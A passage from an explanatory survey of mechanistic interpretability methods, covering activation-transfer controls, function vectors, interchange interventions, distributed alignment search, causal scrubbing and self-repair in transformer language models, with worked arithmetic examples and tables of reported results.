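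If that head's activation causes the model to add, copying it from an addition question into a subtraction question should make the model add there too. Quirke paired questions with the same template and answer format, copied the head's activations from the source prompt into the target prompt, and measured the probability of the source prompt's answer.

A rise in that probability isn't enough to show that the patch moved the operation. Suppose the source prompt is (2 + 3) × 4 and the target is (2 − 3) × 4, whose correct answer is −4. If the patch moves only the intermediate result, 5, the target's answer changes to 20, just as it would if the model had switched to addition. Moving the 5 from (6 − 1) × 4 would also give 20, even though that source prompt uses subtraction.

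Quirke therefore used several controls. A same-computation control takes the activation from a prompt that asks for the same operation as the target. A same-answer control takes it from a prompt with a different operation but the same answer. A same-prompt control gives the target its own activation, which should change nothing. A random control tests whether any disturbance of the same size has a similar effect. A transfer counts as successful only if it outperforms the relevant controls and changes which answer the model ranks first.

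Moving the Qwen head's activations from time addition to time subtraction raised the log-probability of the source answer by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as likely. The same-computation control raised it by 1.338, making it about 3.8 times as likely. Other answers associated with the source prompt also became more likely, as did impossible and wrongly formatted answers. Quirke concludes that the activation carries broad information about the source prompt, and that the experiment gives no evidence of a specific instruction to add.

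This transfer covered all prompt positions, while the repair score of 0.82 came from the second half of the prompt. The five-head set allows a closer comparison because both of its experiments covered the whole prompt. Restoring the five heads' activations repaired 0.72 of the damage, but transferring them raised the source answer by 1.328, again less than the control's 1.600.

Quirke also tested other heads for transfer after a successful repair at prompt positions, but they gave no better evidence. In the table, L8H11 means head 11 in layer 8.

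| Model and questions | Heads | Damage repaired | Change in source answer's log-probability | Further result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 | Almost no effect |
| Llama, comparison | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.210 | Source answer became less likely |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.015 | No change in the top answer |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 | No change in the top answer |
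| Mistral, dates | Set of five | 0.98 | −0.006 | No change in the top answer |
| Mistral, comparison | L8H1 | 0.95 | +0.126 | Source answer gained 0.236 on the right answer, against 0.279 in a same-comparison control |
| Mistral, comparison | Set of five | 0.83 | +0.088 | Accuracy fell from 0.730 to 0.645, against 0.725 to 0.600 in a same-answer control |

The single Mistral comparison head changed 4.6% of answers, and the set changed 9.9%. Without the controls, these changes might have looked like a partial transfer of the operation.

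Quirke also found a group of directions in another Qwen head that carry information about ordered choices, such as largest and smallest. Adding the corresponding signal at a later layer raised the source answer's log-probability by 0.222, and stronger signals had larger effects. But adding the signal changed no answers on ten prompts where the model was nearly undecided, and same-answer controls could move the scores by a similar amount.

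A further experiment used (a ± b) × c, almost the same expression as the example above. Quirke calculated the average difference in Qwen's residual stream between prompts with a plus and prompts with a minus, then added this difference while the model generated its answer. A successful switch would change the answer to (2 + 3) × 4 from 20 to −4. Probes could easily decode the operation from this direction, but Qwen gave the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials each way. The 95% confidence interval for that rate extends to 10.9%, well below the 30% reference Quirke had chosen in advance. The result was the same for (a ± b) + c. In the multiplication version, the intervention barely affected the output when switching one way, so that half of the result is weaker evidence.

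### Where transfer works

Some activations carry a task from one prompt to another. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found them with a restoration test. They gave a model prompts containing several worked examples of a task, such as words followed by their antonyms, and saved each attention head's average output across the prompts. They then patched these averages into prompts whose examples had the wrong answers, and selected the heads that best restored the right answer. The sum of the selected heads' averages is a function vector.

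*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes how such a vector works. Adding the antonym vector to the prompt "good:", which has no examples, makes the model answer "bad". The answer depends on the new word, so the vector can't simply contain a saved answer.

But the vector may only identify the task, with later layers doing the computation. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) points out that function-vector experiments do not by themselves distinguish a fixed direction for a task from an operation that depends on the input. In the arithmetic example, such an experiment alone would not show whether it had transferred a signal to add or the computation that adds the numbers.

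An activation can also transfer without being decodable, the reverse of what happened with Quirke's heads. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes function vectors that change a model's answer even though the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations directly into next-token scores, does not reveal the answer. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) moved activations between formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.1-70B, the heads with the largest effects were again function-vector heads, even though their activations differ between formats, and did not include the heads that represent a concept the same way across formats. A stable, readable representation is therefore a poor guide to which activation will transfer.

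Quirke used a function vector to check that the method could detect a transferable activation. In Qwen, adding the vector to comparison prompts that did not specify the task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, the success rate stayed at zero. The check therefore succeeded only on prompts with missing instructions, while the head experiments required the model to override an instruction.

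The only positive result for overriding comes from a much smaller model. Quirke trained three copies of a two-layer transformer to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit. All three learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the choice of operation compactly at the position of the instruction. In that copy, the intervention raised the rate of switched answers from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the strongest random control. The other two copies had no such compact state to move, so they could not be used to test the method.

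### What a failed transfer leaves open

A component can be essential to a process even if transferring its activation to another prompt has no effect. In the arithmetic model, suppose one component passes c to the multiplier. Ablating it destroys the answer, and restoring its activation brings the answer back. Moving that activation from (2 + 3) × 4 to (2 − 3) × 4 changes nothing, because c is 4 in both prompts. The failed transfer shows that this component does not choose between adding and subtracting, but the model still can't compute the answer without it.

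The choice of operation may also depend on several components at once. If an experimenter patches only one of them, the others still carry the target prompt's instruction and may override the patch. *Steerable but Not Decodable* offers some evidence that the spread of information affects recovery. In its experiments, patching activations between differently worded prompts for the same task gave an average recovery of only 0.10 to 0.30. Recovery was lower in an instruction-tuned Gemma model (0.101) than in the Llama models (0.275 to 0.295), even though Gemma was more accurate on the original task. The paper's explanation is that Gemma spreads the effect over more layers, so a patch at one layer recovers less.

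Quirke's coverage is also limited. The full transfer test with matched controls covered roughly eight of the 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of question. It tested selected attention heads and some sets of them, but not MLP layers or most possible groups of components. The transfer's effect (1.209) did not exceed the control's (1.338), but the head-transfer results lack formal confidence intervals, so this small gap does not prove that the control's effect is larger.

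Quirke therefore does not conclude that these models lack a portable instruction to add or subtract. The study suggests that the Llama comparison heads and Mistral date heads may have a more modest role, maintaining information about the prompt that later components need. Such a head would be part of the process even if its activation were useless in another prompt.

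## Testing the intermediate steps

An experimenter can calculate a recovered fraction for an intermediate step as well as for the answer. In the formula for *R*, *m* then measures something inside the model, such as how strongly a later head attends to a particular token. For example, when the model that computes (a + b) × c with an adder and a multiplier runs on the clean prompt (2 + 3) × 4, the adder outputs 5 and the model answers 20. On the corrupted prompt (4 + 3) × 4, the adder outputs 7 and the model answers 28. Copying the clean value of a into the corrupted run returns the adder's output to 5 and the answer to 20, so both recover 100%. Copying the clean answer into the last layer also gives 20 but leaves the adder's output at 7, so the answer recovers 100% and the adder's output recovers 0%.

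Zhang and Nanda tested an intermediate step in the IOI circuit by measuring the Name Movers' attention. Their measurements support the claim that the S-Inhibition heads steer the Name Movers, whereas recovering the answer alone would not.

An internal measurement can show that an intermediate step has not returned, but it cannot show that the model uses a step that has returned. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something: the state carries the information, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong. Measuring the state checks only the first. To check the second, an experimenter has to change the state and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

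### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) use it in *Causal Abstraction* as a common language for many interpretability methods, including activation patching and causal tracing. The researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one, and pairs each variable with a separate part of the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching part.

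The usual test is an interchange intervention, which uses two prompts, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the network on the source, saves the activation that supposedly holds the variable, and patches it into the run on the base. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives the answer the network is predicted to produce.

Suppose the base prompt is (2 + 3) × 4 and the source prompt is (6 + 1) × 9. If the patched activation holds the sum, the network should multiply 7 by 4 and answer 28, which is not the correct answer to either prompt. Other hypotheses about what the activation holds predict different answers.

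| What the patched activation holds | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The sum, a + b | 7 × 4 = 28 |
| Only a | (6 + 3) × 4 = 36 |
| Only b | (2 + 1) × 4 = 12 |
| The product a × c | 54 + 12 = 66 |
| The final answer | 63 |
| Nothing the model uses | 20 |

The source must have a different value of c, because with (6 + 1) × 4 as the source, moving the sum and moving the final answer would both give 28.

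Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of prompt pairs on which the network gives the predicted answer:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,M(b_i, s_i) = A(b_i, s_i)\,\big]$$

Here $M(b_i, s_i)$ is the network's top answer on base $b_i$ after the patch from source $s_i$, and $A(b_i, s_i)$ is the algorithm's answer after the same exchange. The choice of pairs affects the score. If the base and source have the same sum, the algorithm's answer stays the same, so a patch that does nothing passes. For a yes-or-no variable, about half of all random pairs can have matching values, so an IIA of 50% may mean that the patch has no effect.

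Interchange interventions also distinguish between repairs that restore the answer equally well. Suppose an experimenter ablates the adder, repairs the model, runs both prompts through it, and patches the residual stream direction that holds the sum. If the repair writes a saved 20 into the last layer, the answer stays at 20. It also stays at 20 if the repair fixes the adder's output at a saved 5, because the source run then has a sum of 5 too. If another component recomputes the sum, the answer changes to 28, as it does in the intact model. To detect that another component has replaced the adder, the experimenter has to patch the adder's own output. This changes the answer to 28 in the intact model but has no effect in the repaired one, because the ablated adder outputs zero on both prompts.

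### Distributed alignment search

In early work on causal abstraction, researchers had to guess which parts of a network to pair with each variable. As Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out, a wrong guess could make them miss a structure that was there.

Guessing where a network stores a variable is hard because the network can spread it over many neurons. Suppose two neurons in the arithmetic model output S + c and S − c, where S is the sum. On the base prompt they output 9 and 1, and on the source prompt 16 and −2. Patching only the first neuron gives 16 and 1, which correspond to S = 8.5 and c = 7.5, so the model answers 63.75. But an experimenter who describes the activations by their average (S) and half their difference (c) can patch S alone. The neurons then output 11 and 3, and the model answers 28.

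Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a change of coordinates. The experimenter chooses an algorithm, a variable, a place in the network and the number of dimensions to patch. DAS then looks for a subspace, meaning a set of directions in activation space, and patches only the part of the activation that lies in it:

$$h' = h_b + P\,(h_s - h_b)$$

In this formula, $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and source prompts, and *P* projects a vector onto the subspace. The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the subspace to make the patched network give the answers the algorithm predicts. The experimenter then measures IIA on pairs held back from training.

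*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a successful case. A network is trained to take two pairs of objects and answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. Researchers could not find these two results in separate groups of the network's neurons, but they found them after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer.

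### Fitting any algorithm to any network

DAS trains the alignment to produce the answers that the hypothesis predicts, so a high IIA may partly reflect what the alignment has learned. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. If the alignment can be any reversible function instead of a rotation, any algorithm for a task fits any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

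- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network loses no information about the input.
- Every layer has at least one activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the proof works because each activation identifies its input. A sufficiently flexible alignment function can therefore compute any variable from the activation and, after the exchange, choose an activation that leads to the required answer. The alignment itself then performs the algorithm's computation, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. They consider the assumptions reasonable for most language models, though the second and third can fail in some settings.

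Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. They used reversible neural networks as alignments. In a small network with random weights, the most complex alignments reached an IIA of over 80% on the task with two pairs of objects. For IOI, they tested an algorithm whose only variable is whether the giver is the first or second person named. They fitted it to Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In models with random weights, the IIA was 100% at every size.

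In a network trained on the task with two pairs, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the intermediate results are harder to access there. This difference disappeared with the flexible alignments, which gave nearly perfect IIA in every layer.

With rotations, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) followed the models' abilities more closely. In the largest Pythia model, it came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. But it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

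A low IIA can mislead too. When Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that copies the first object before comparing anything, all types of alignment scored about 50%. Further experiments suggested that the network held the object's identity but the alignments were too small to extract it. A low score is therefore grounds for rejecting a claim that the network holds the variable in a particular place and form, but the network could still hold it in another form.

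*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* replies to the theorem by separating implementation from explanation. It accepts that every such network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, because the alignment lets an experimenter control the network as the algorithm predicts. But a good explanation must also predict behaviour on new inputs. A child who solves the matching task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair should also be able to solve it with arrows. An alignment that has little to do with how the system works is unlikely to support such predictions. This is one argument for linear alignments, since later components can easily read linear information.

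Sutter and colleagues have evidence for the same point, since their flexible alignment for IOI had a low IIA when the names in the test prompts differed from those used in training. The two papers therefore agree that an alignment should work on new data. They disagree mainly about whether there is a principled reason to require linearity, and Sutter and colleagues know of none that covers every case. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that linear alignments can pass by joining two unrelated directions, so requiring linearity is not a complete safeguard either.

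### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a hypothesis without training an alignment. An interchange intervention checks that the answer changes as predicted, while causal scrubbing checks that it stays the same. If two prompts give a component the same value according to the hypothesis, then exchanging that component's activations between them should do no harm. The method makes many such exchanges at once:

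1. The researcher writes the model as a graph of components and the hypothesis as a smaller graph of variables, and pairs each variable with a component.
2. The algorithm picks a reference prompt at random.
3. Starting from the output, it finds the components that supply the output directly. For each one that matters according to the hypothesis, it draws a random prompt on which the matching variable has the same value as on the reference prompt.
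4. For the components that don't matter according to the hypothesis, it draws any prompt at random.
5. It treats each prompt from step 3 as a new reference and repeats the process for the components one step earlier, until it reaches the input.
6. It computes the model's output from this mixture of activations and compares it with the right answer for the original reference prompt. It then averages the loss, a measure of prediction error, over many reference prompts.

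Suppose the reference is (2 + 3) × 4 and the hypothesis is that the model adds a and b, then multiplies by c. The adder's output can come from (1 + 4) × 9, where the sum is also 5, and c can come from (7 + 8) × 4. One step earlier, the adder's inputs, 1 and 4, can come from two further prompts. The model still answers 20. If the hypothesis were that the adder's output depends only on a, scrubbing could replace that output with the one from (2 + 8) × 9, where a is also 2, and the answer would become 40.

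The score is the loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

This score is *R* with *m* set to the negative of the loss. The baseline $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after randomly reassigning the model's outputs to other prompts. *Causal scrubbing* warns in its appendix that the score means little as a fraction.

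### Results on brackets and repeated text

Redwood Research first scrubbed a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. According to the hypothesis, two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A third checks that no closing bracket comes before its partner. This description recovered 93% of the loss. Adding an account of how the first two heads get their information lowered the score to 88%, and adding one for the third head instead lowered it to 84%. Adding both lowered it to 72%. A more detailed hypothesis permits more exchanges (up to 51 prompts in one run), so it has more ways to fail.

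A score of 72% is lower than a model could get by ignoring its input. The shuffled model had a loss of 4.30, the intact model 0.0003 and the fully scrubbed model 1.22. Since 26% of the strings were balanced, a model that always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573 and score 87%. But the scrubbed model still classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". So it retained some of the computation, but confident mistakes greatly increased its loss.

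The second test concerned induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text. If "Dursley" has appeared before as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", an induction head at a later "urs" attends to the earlier "ley" and makes "ley" a more likely next token. In the standard account, a head in the previous layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The induction head's query (what it looks for) and value (what it copies) come from the token embeddings, and its key (what it matches the query against) comes from that earlier head.

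*Causal Scrubbing Results on Induction Heads* tested this account in a two-layer model without MLPs, first for each of the three inputs separately and then for all three together. In this test, 0% is the loss when the induction heads receive a different text (0.213), and 100% is the intact model's loss (0.160).

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
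| Also includes other first-layer heads, with their average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead describes three of those heads by a simple rule, for queries only | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The researchers preferred the last hypothesis to the one that scored 91%, because it is more specific about what the earlier heads do. In every row, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. If this pattern held for longer explanations, ten steps that each scored 90% would together score about 35%.

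It is unclear how high a score should be. One author wrote a few months later, in the comments on *Causal Scrubbing*, that they had been wrong to think they knew what the scores meant. They suggested instead judging explanations by how useful they are, for example in finding inputs that cause the model to make mistakes. Another commenter applied a separate version of the method to published explanations of how small models do modular arithmetic and found that the explanations held up quite well.

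### Restricting the paths in the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit's ordinary score of 87% comes from a test that lets its heads and the MLP layers pass information to one another by any remaining route. The test therefore checks the choice of heads more than the diagram of their interactions.

One of the circuit's discoverers later tested it with causal scrubbing at Redwood Research and posted the results in a comment on the discoverers' summary of their work. In the first experiment, information could pass between heads only along the routes in the published diagram, with separate routes for queries, keys and values at each token position. MLP layers could still be part of any route, since the original study hadn't tried to explain them. The circuit kept 50% of the logit difference. In the second experiment, heads within the circuit could affect one another only directly, without MLP layers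 in between, and the circuit kept 22%.

| Test | What the test preserves | Share of logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faithfulness | 26 heads and all MLP layers, connected by any remaining route | 87% |
| Scrubbing, first experiment | The circuit's routes, with MLP layers allowed on them | 50% |
| Scrubbing, second experiment | Only direct connections between heads within the circuit | 22% |

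The drop from 50% to 22% suggests that MLP layers carry or transform much of what the heads pass on. The drop from 87% to 50% is harder to interpret because scrubbing uses values from other prompts instead of averages, which can by itself lower this circuit's score. But part of the drop probably reflects routes missing from the diagram.

Results also varied greatly between prompts, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points, both larger than the averages. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the scrubbed model would rank the wrong name above the right one on about a fifth of prompts in the first experiment and over a third in the second. The intact model does so on fewer than 1%.

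Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote *Causal Scrubbing*, later called the method's IOI results mediocre. He wrote that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples, and that the team at Redwood had stopped working on interpretability partly because of its own results. He still thought loss recovered was the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers.

### False hypotheses that pass

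A low score shows that at least one exchange allowed by the hypothesis impairs the model's behaviour, so the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete as stated. A high score is weaker evidence, because false hypotheses can also score well.

Causal scrubbing can accept a false hypothesis when the effects of scrubbing cancel out across inputs. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on artificial graphs whose true structure was known. The method rejected many false hypotheses but accepted some where scrubbing improved the output on some inputs and worsened it on others. As with other averaged scores, the result can then be 100% even if the scrubbed output differs from the original on every prompt.

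Comparing the two models' outputs on each input would expose this. In an appendix, Redwood argues against comparing full distributions of outputs, because a hypothesis would then have to explain random noise in the model as well as the reasons for its good performance. This is reasonable if the goal is to explain why a model does well, but a researcher who wants to understand its failures needs to compare outputs on each input.

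Leaving out harmful components, such as the IOI circuit's Negative Name Movers, can raise the score here, as it does in a faithfulness test. Scrubbing can also improve a model when two components make errors that tend to go in the same direction, because taking their activations from different prompts makes the errors partly cancel.

Scrubbing also cannot distinguish variables that always change together in the data. If c is 4 in every prompt, two prompts have the same sum exactly when they have the same final answer. The hypothesis that a component holds the sum then allows the same exchanges as the hypothesis that it holds the answer, so both get the same score. An incomplete hypothesis can also score well. In an earlier version of the bracket hypothesis, the first two heads checked only the number of brackets and not whether the string started with an opening one. That version recovered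 88%, and the researchers noted that they couldn't have known from the score alone that something was missing.

Some true hypotheses are hard to test. Scrubbing needs other prompts on which a variable has exactly the same value, and the dataset may contain none if the variable is very specific. The number of calculations can also grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

*A Comparison of Causal Scrubbing, Causal Abstractions, and Related Methods* shows that causal scrubbing and interchange interventions each accept some hypotheses that the other rejects, so passing both is stronger evidence than passing only one. Redwood Research proposed another safeguard, in which an opponent may add detail to a hypothesis wherever this changes the score most. If a hypothesis scored well only because it left out the Negative Name Movers, the opponent could add them and the score would change.

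## When other components make up for the one removed

Ablating a component often does less damage than its contribution to the answer would suggest, because later components compensate for some of the loss. This self-repair brings back part of the behaviour before the experimenter has restored anything.

### A worked case

Suppose a model has a logit difference of 4.0, and one attention head directly supplies 2.0 of it. Ablating the head removes that 2.0, but later components make up 1.4 of the loss (70%), so the logit difference falls only to 3.4, a drop of 0.6. To measure the head's full direct contribution of 2.0, the experimenter can ablate it while holding all later components at their outputs from the intact run.

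This full 2.0 is the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the score minus the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

In the example, this is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4. (Rushing and Nanda use the logit of the right token as the score.)

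Self-repair also shrinks the denominator of the recovered fraction, from 2.0 to 0.6. If a researcher ablates the head and then patches another component, raising the logit difference by 0.6, the recovered fraction is 100%, although the patch supplied only 30% of what the head did. With the smaller denominator, an error of 0.1 in the patched score changes the recovered fraction by 17 percentage points instead of 5. If self-repair is complete, the denominator is zero and the recovered fraction is undefined.

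Restoring the head itself distorts the result less. If the later components respond in proportion, restoring half of the head's output recovers 50% of the lost logit difference in both cases: it rises from 3.4 to 3.7 when those components are free to respond, and from 2.0 to 3.0 when the experimenter holds them fixed. The distortion arises when a patch restores the answer without returning the later components to normal.

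Two mechanisms produce these numbers. One is a backup component that does nothing in the intact model and adds 1.4 when the head is removed. The other is an erasing component that responds to the head by subtracting 1.4 in the intact model, so it stops when the head is removed.

| Mechanism and run | Head | Responding component | Everything else | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
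| Backup, head ablated | 0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Erasure, intact | 2.0 | −1.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Erasure, head ablated | 0 | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Holding the responding component at its intact value gives 2.0 in both cases, so this measurement cannot distinguish them either. But the model's process differs between them. A backup does the head's job by another route, whereas with erasure nothing replaces the head, and the model loses both the head's signal and the component that was reducing it.

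### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking whether they had found every Name Mover in the IOI circuit. They ablated the three they knew of at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching in the ablated model showed that other heads were now writing the right name into the answer. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest direct effects and named them Backup Name Movers.

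These backup heads behave differently from one another in the intact model. Four resemble Name Movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the repeated name, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. "Backup" therefore describes what they do after the damage, not a role they share in the intact model.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backup heads contribute in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at the outputs they had in the intact model lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which shows that the model relied on the change in those outputs. This drop was smaller than the 1.11 the backup heads had added, perhaps because other components also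 adjusted.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated each attention and MLP layer at the last token by substituting values from 15 other prompts, then compared the damage with the layer's direct effect on the model's top answer.

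For most layers and prompts, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer did less damage than the layer's direct effect, although it should do at least as much because it also deprives later layers of information. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than it had in the intact model. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

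At middle layers, the later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation increased roughly linearly with the ablated layer's direct effect. This relationship was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation.

Only part of this came from attention layers that increased their contribution. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less after an ablation. This change accounted for almost all of the response at layer 23. The name therefore fits only part of the effect, because an MLP layer that lowers the logit less is not doing what the ablated layer did.

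McGrath and colleagues could not explain why models can compensate for a removed component, since this kind of damage never occurs in normal use. They conjecture that training occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would favour networks that can compensate for the damage.

### Several partial causes

Because ablating a whole layer is a drastic change and factual prompts are a narrow test, Rushing and Nanda used resample ablation on individual attention heads, with ordinary text that included a million tokens of training text for the Pythia models. Self-repair appeared in models of several families and sizes, mostly in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later components overcorrected, making the right token more likely than in the intact model.

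One cause was a step that researchers often treat as a technicality. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its size, an operation called LayerNorm. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. For a head with no other components after it, the change in the right token's logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

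where *S* and *S′* are the scaling factors before and after the ablation. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio *S/S′* is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has responded. The same ratio would add only 0.08 to a logit difference of 4.0, so this kind of self-repair matters much less for logit differences.

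On the tokens where heads had their largest direct effects, LayerNorm offset about 30% of the direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda consider this figure rough because they had to limit each token's fraction to between 0 and 100% to avoid extreme values. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

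Erasing neurons were another cause of this compensation. Before one head in Pythia-160M was ablated, the neuron that later repaired most of the damage was typically lowering the correct token's logit. After the ablation, it lowered that logit less. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. The important neurons vary with the text, and in the Pythia experiment no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

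Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and many layers reduce whatever error remains. If an early head has not done a task, a later head can still read the signal that the task needs doing. Rushing and Nanda found some support for this in the IOI circuit, where the backup heads began copying the name when given the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. But induction heads and the heads that supply them did not seem to have backups.

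Rushing and Nanda recommend that experimenters avoid zero ablation, hold the LayerNorm factor fixed, or use path patching. They are not very pessimistic about finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and usually still stand out after partial self-repair. Components near the cut-off are the most likely to be misclassified.

### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) argues that self-repair happens mainly because later components already respond to the signal in the intact model, and ablation only changes how much of it they receive.

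The experiments use matched true and false statements, which four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families must classify. In each model, one or two neurons carry a little over half of the preference for the right verdict. The experimenters set these core neurons to a chosen value *v* and express it as a dose:

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the original. A dose of 1 leaves the model intact, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 sets the neuron to its value on the partner statement.

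Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Then *m* is 2 and $\Delta$ is −2, so zeroing the neuron on the true statement gives a dose of −2. Zero ablation has reversed the signal and doubled its strength instead of removing it. The same ablation would give a different dose on another pair of statements, which could make self-repair look erratic.

At each dose, the experimenters measured how much a later component *r* contributed to the right verdict, by swapping its activation for the one it has on the partner statement. The contribution follows a straight line:

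$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ describes how the component's contribution changes with the signal from the core neurons, and $\text{own}_r$ is its contribution when that signal is absent. Components with a negative slope are counterweights, which contribute more as the signal weakens, and those with a positive slope are relays, which pass the signal on. The contribution of one counterweight in Gemma rose from −2.1 to +3.9 as the experimenters weakened and then reversed the signal.

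Of the 81 later components that the core neurons could affect, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. At these held-out doses, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance (R²), depending on the model family, and the median error was at most 9% of a component's range. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core neurons' output had steeper slopes (rank correlation 0.73), which suggests that the response is built into the weights.

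The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, so another smooth curve might fit equally well, and the response levels off beyond −1. The fits use averages over hundreds of pairs, so components that switched on at different doses for different pairs could also produce a nearly straight line. The researchers chose the 81 components because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold elsewhere. The main experiments cover only one task and one token position. In a further test on the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all of them counterweights.

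### Do the two accounts conflict?

Rushing and Nanda also found erasing neurons, which lowered the right token's logit before any ablation. After an ablation they lowered it less, which helped make up for the removed component.

Even a backup that does nothing in the intact model can follow the linear law. With $\text{own}_r = 0.7$ and $\gamma_r = -0.7$, a component contributes 0 at a dose of 1, 0.7 at a dose of 0 and 1.4 at a dose of −1. Its contribution grows gradually as the dose falls, though an experimenter who saw only the first and last values might conclude that a dormant component had switched on. Gong and colleagues found something similar in the IOI circuit, where the backup heads contributed more with each additional Name Mover removed.

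The accounts conflict over how much of self-repair a single explanation covers. Rushing and Nanda attribute a substantial share of it to LayerNorm, while *Every Ablation Is a Dose* finds that LayerNorm explains at most 4.5% of the responses checked. Part of this gap may come from the different measures used, since LayerNorm affects a single logit more than a difference between logits. The interventions also differ, because swapping a neuron's value does not necessarily shrink the residual stream as removing a head does. The dose experiment has not shown that uneven doses cause the variation Rushing and Nanda saw on ordinary text. For now, the linear law is good evidence about how certain components respond to a certain signal, but it does not overturn the evidence that self-repair in general has several causes.

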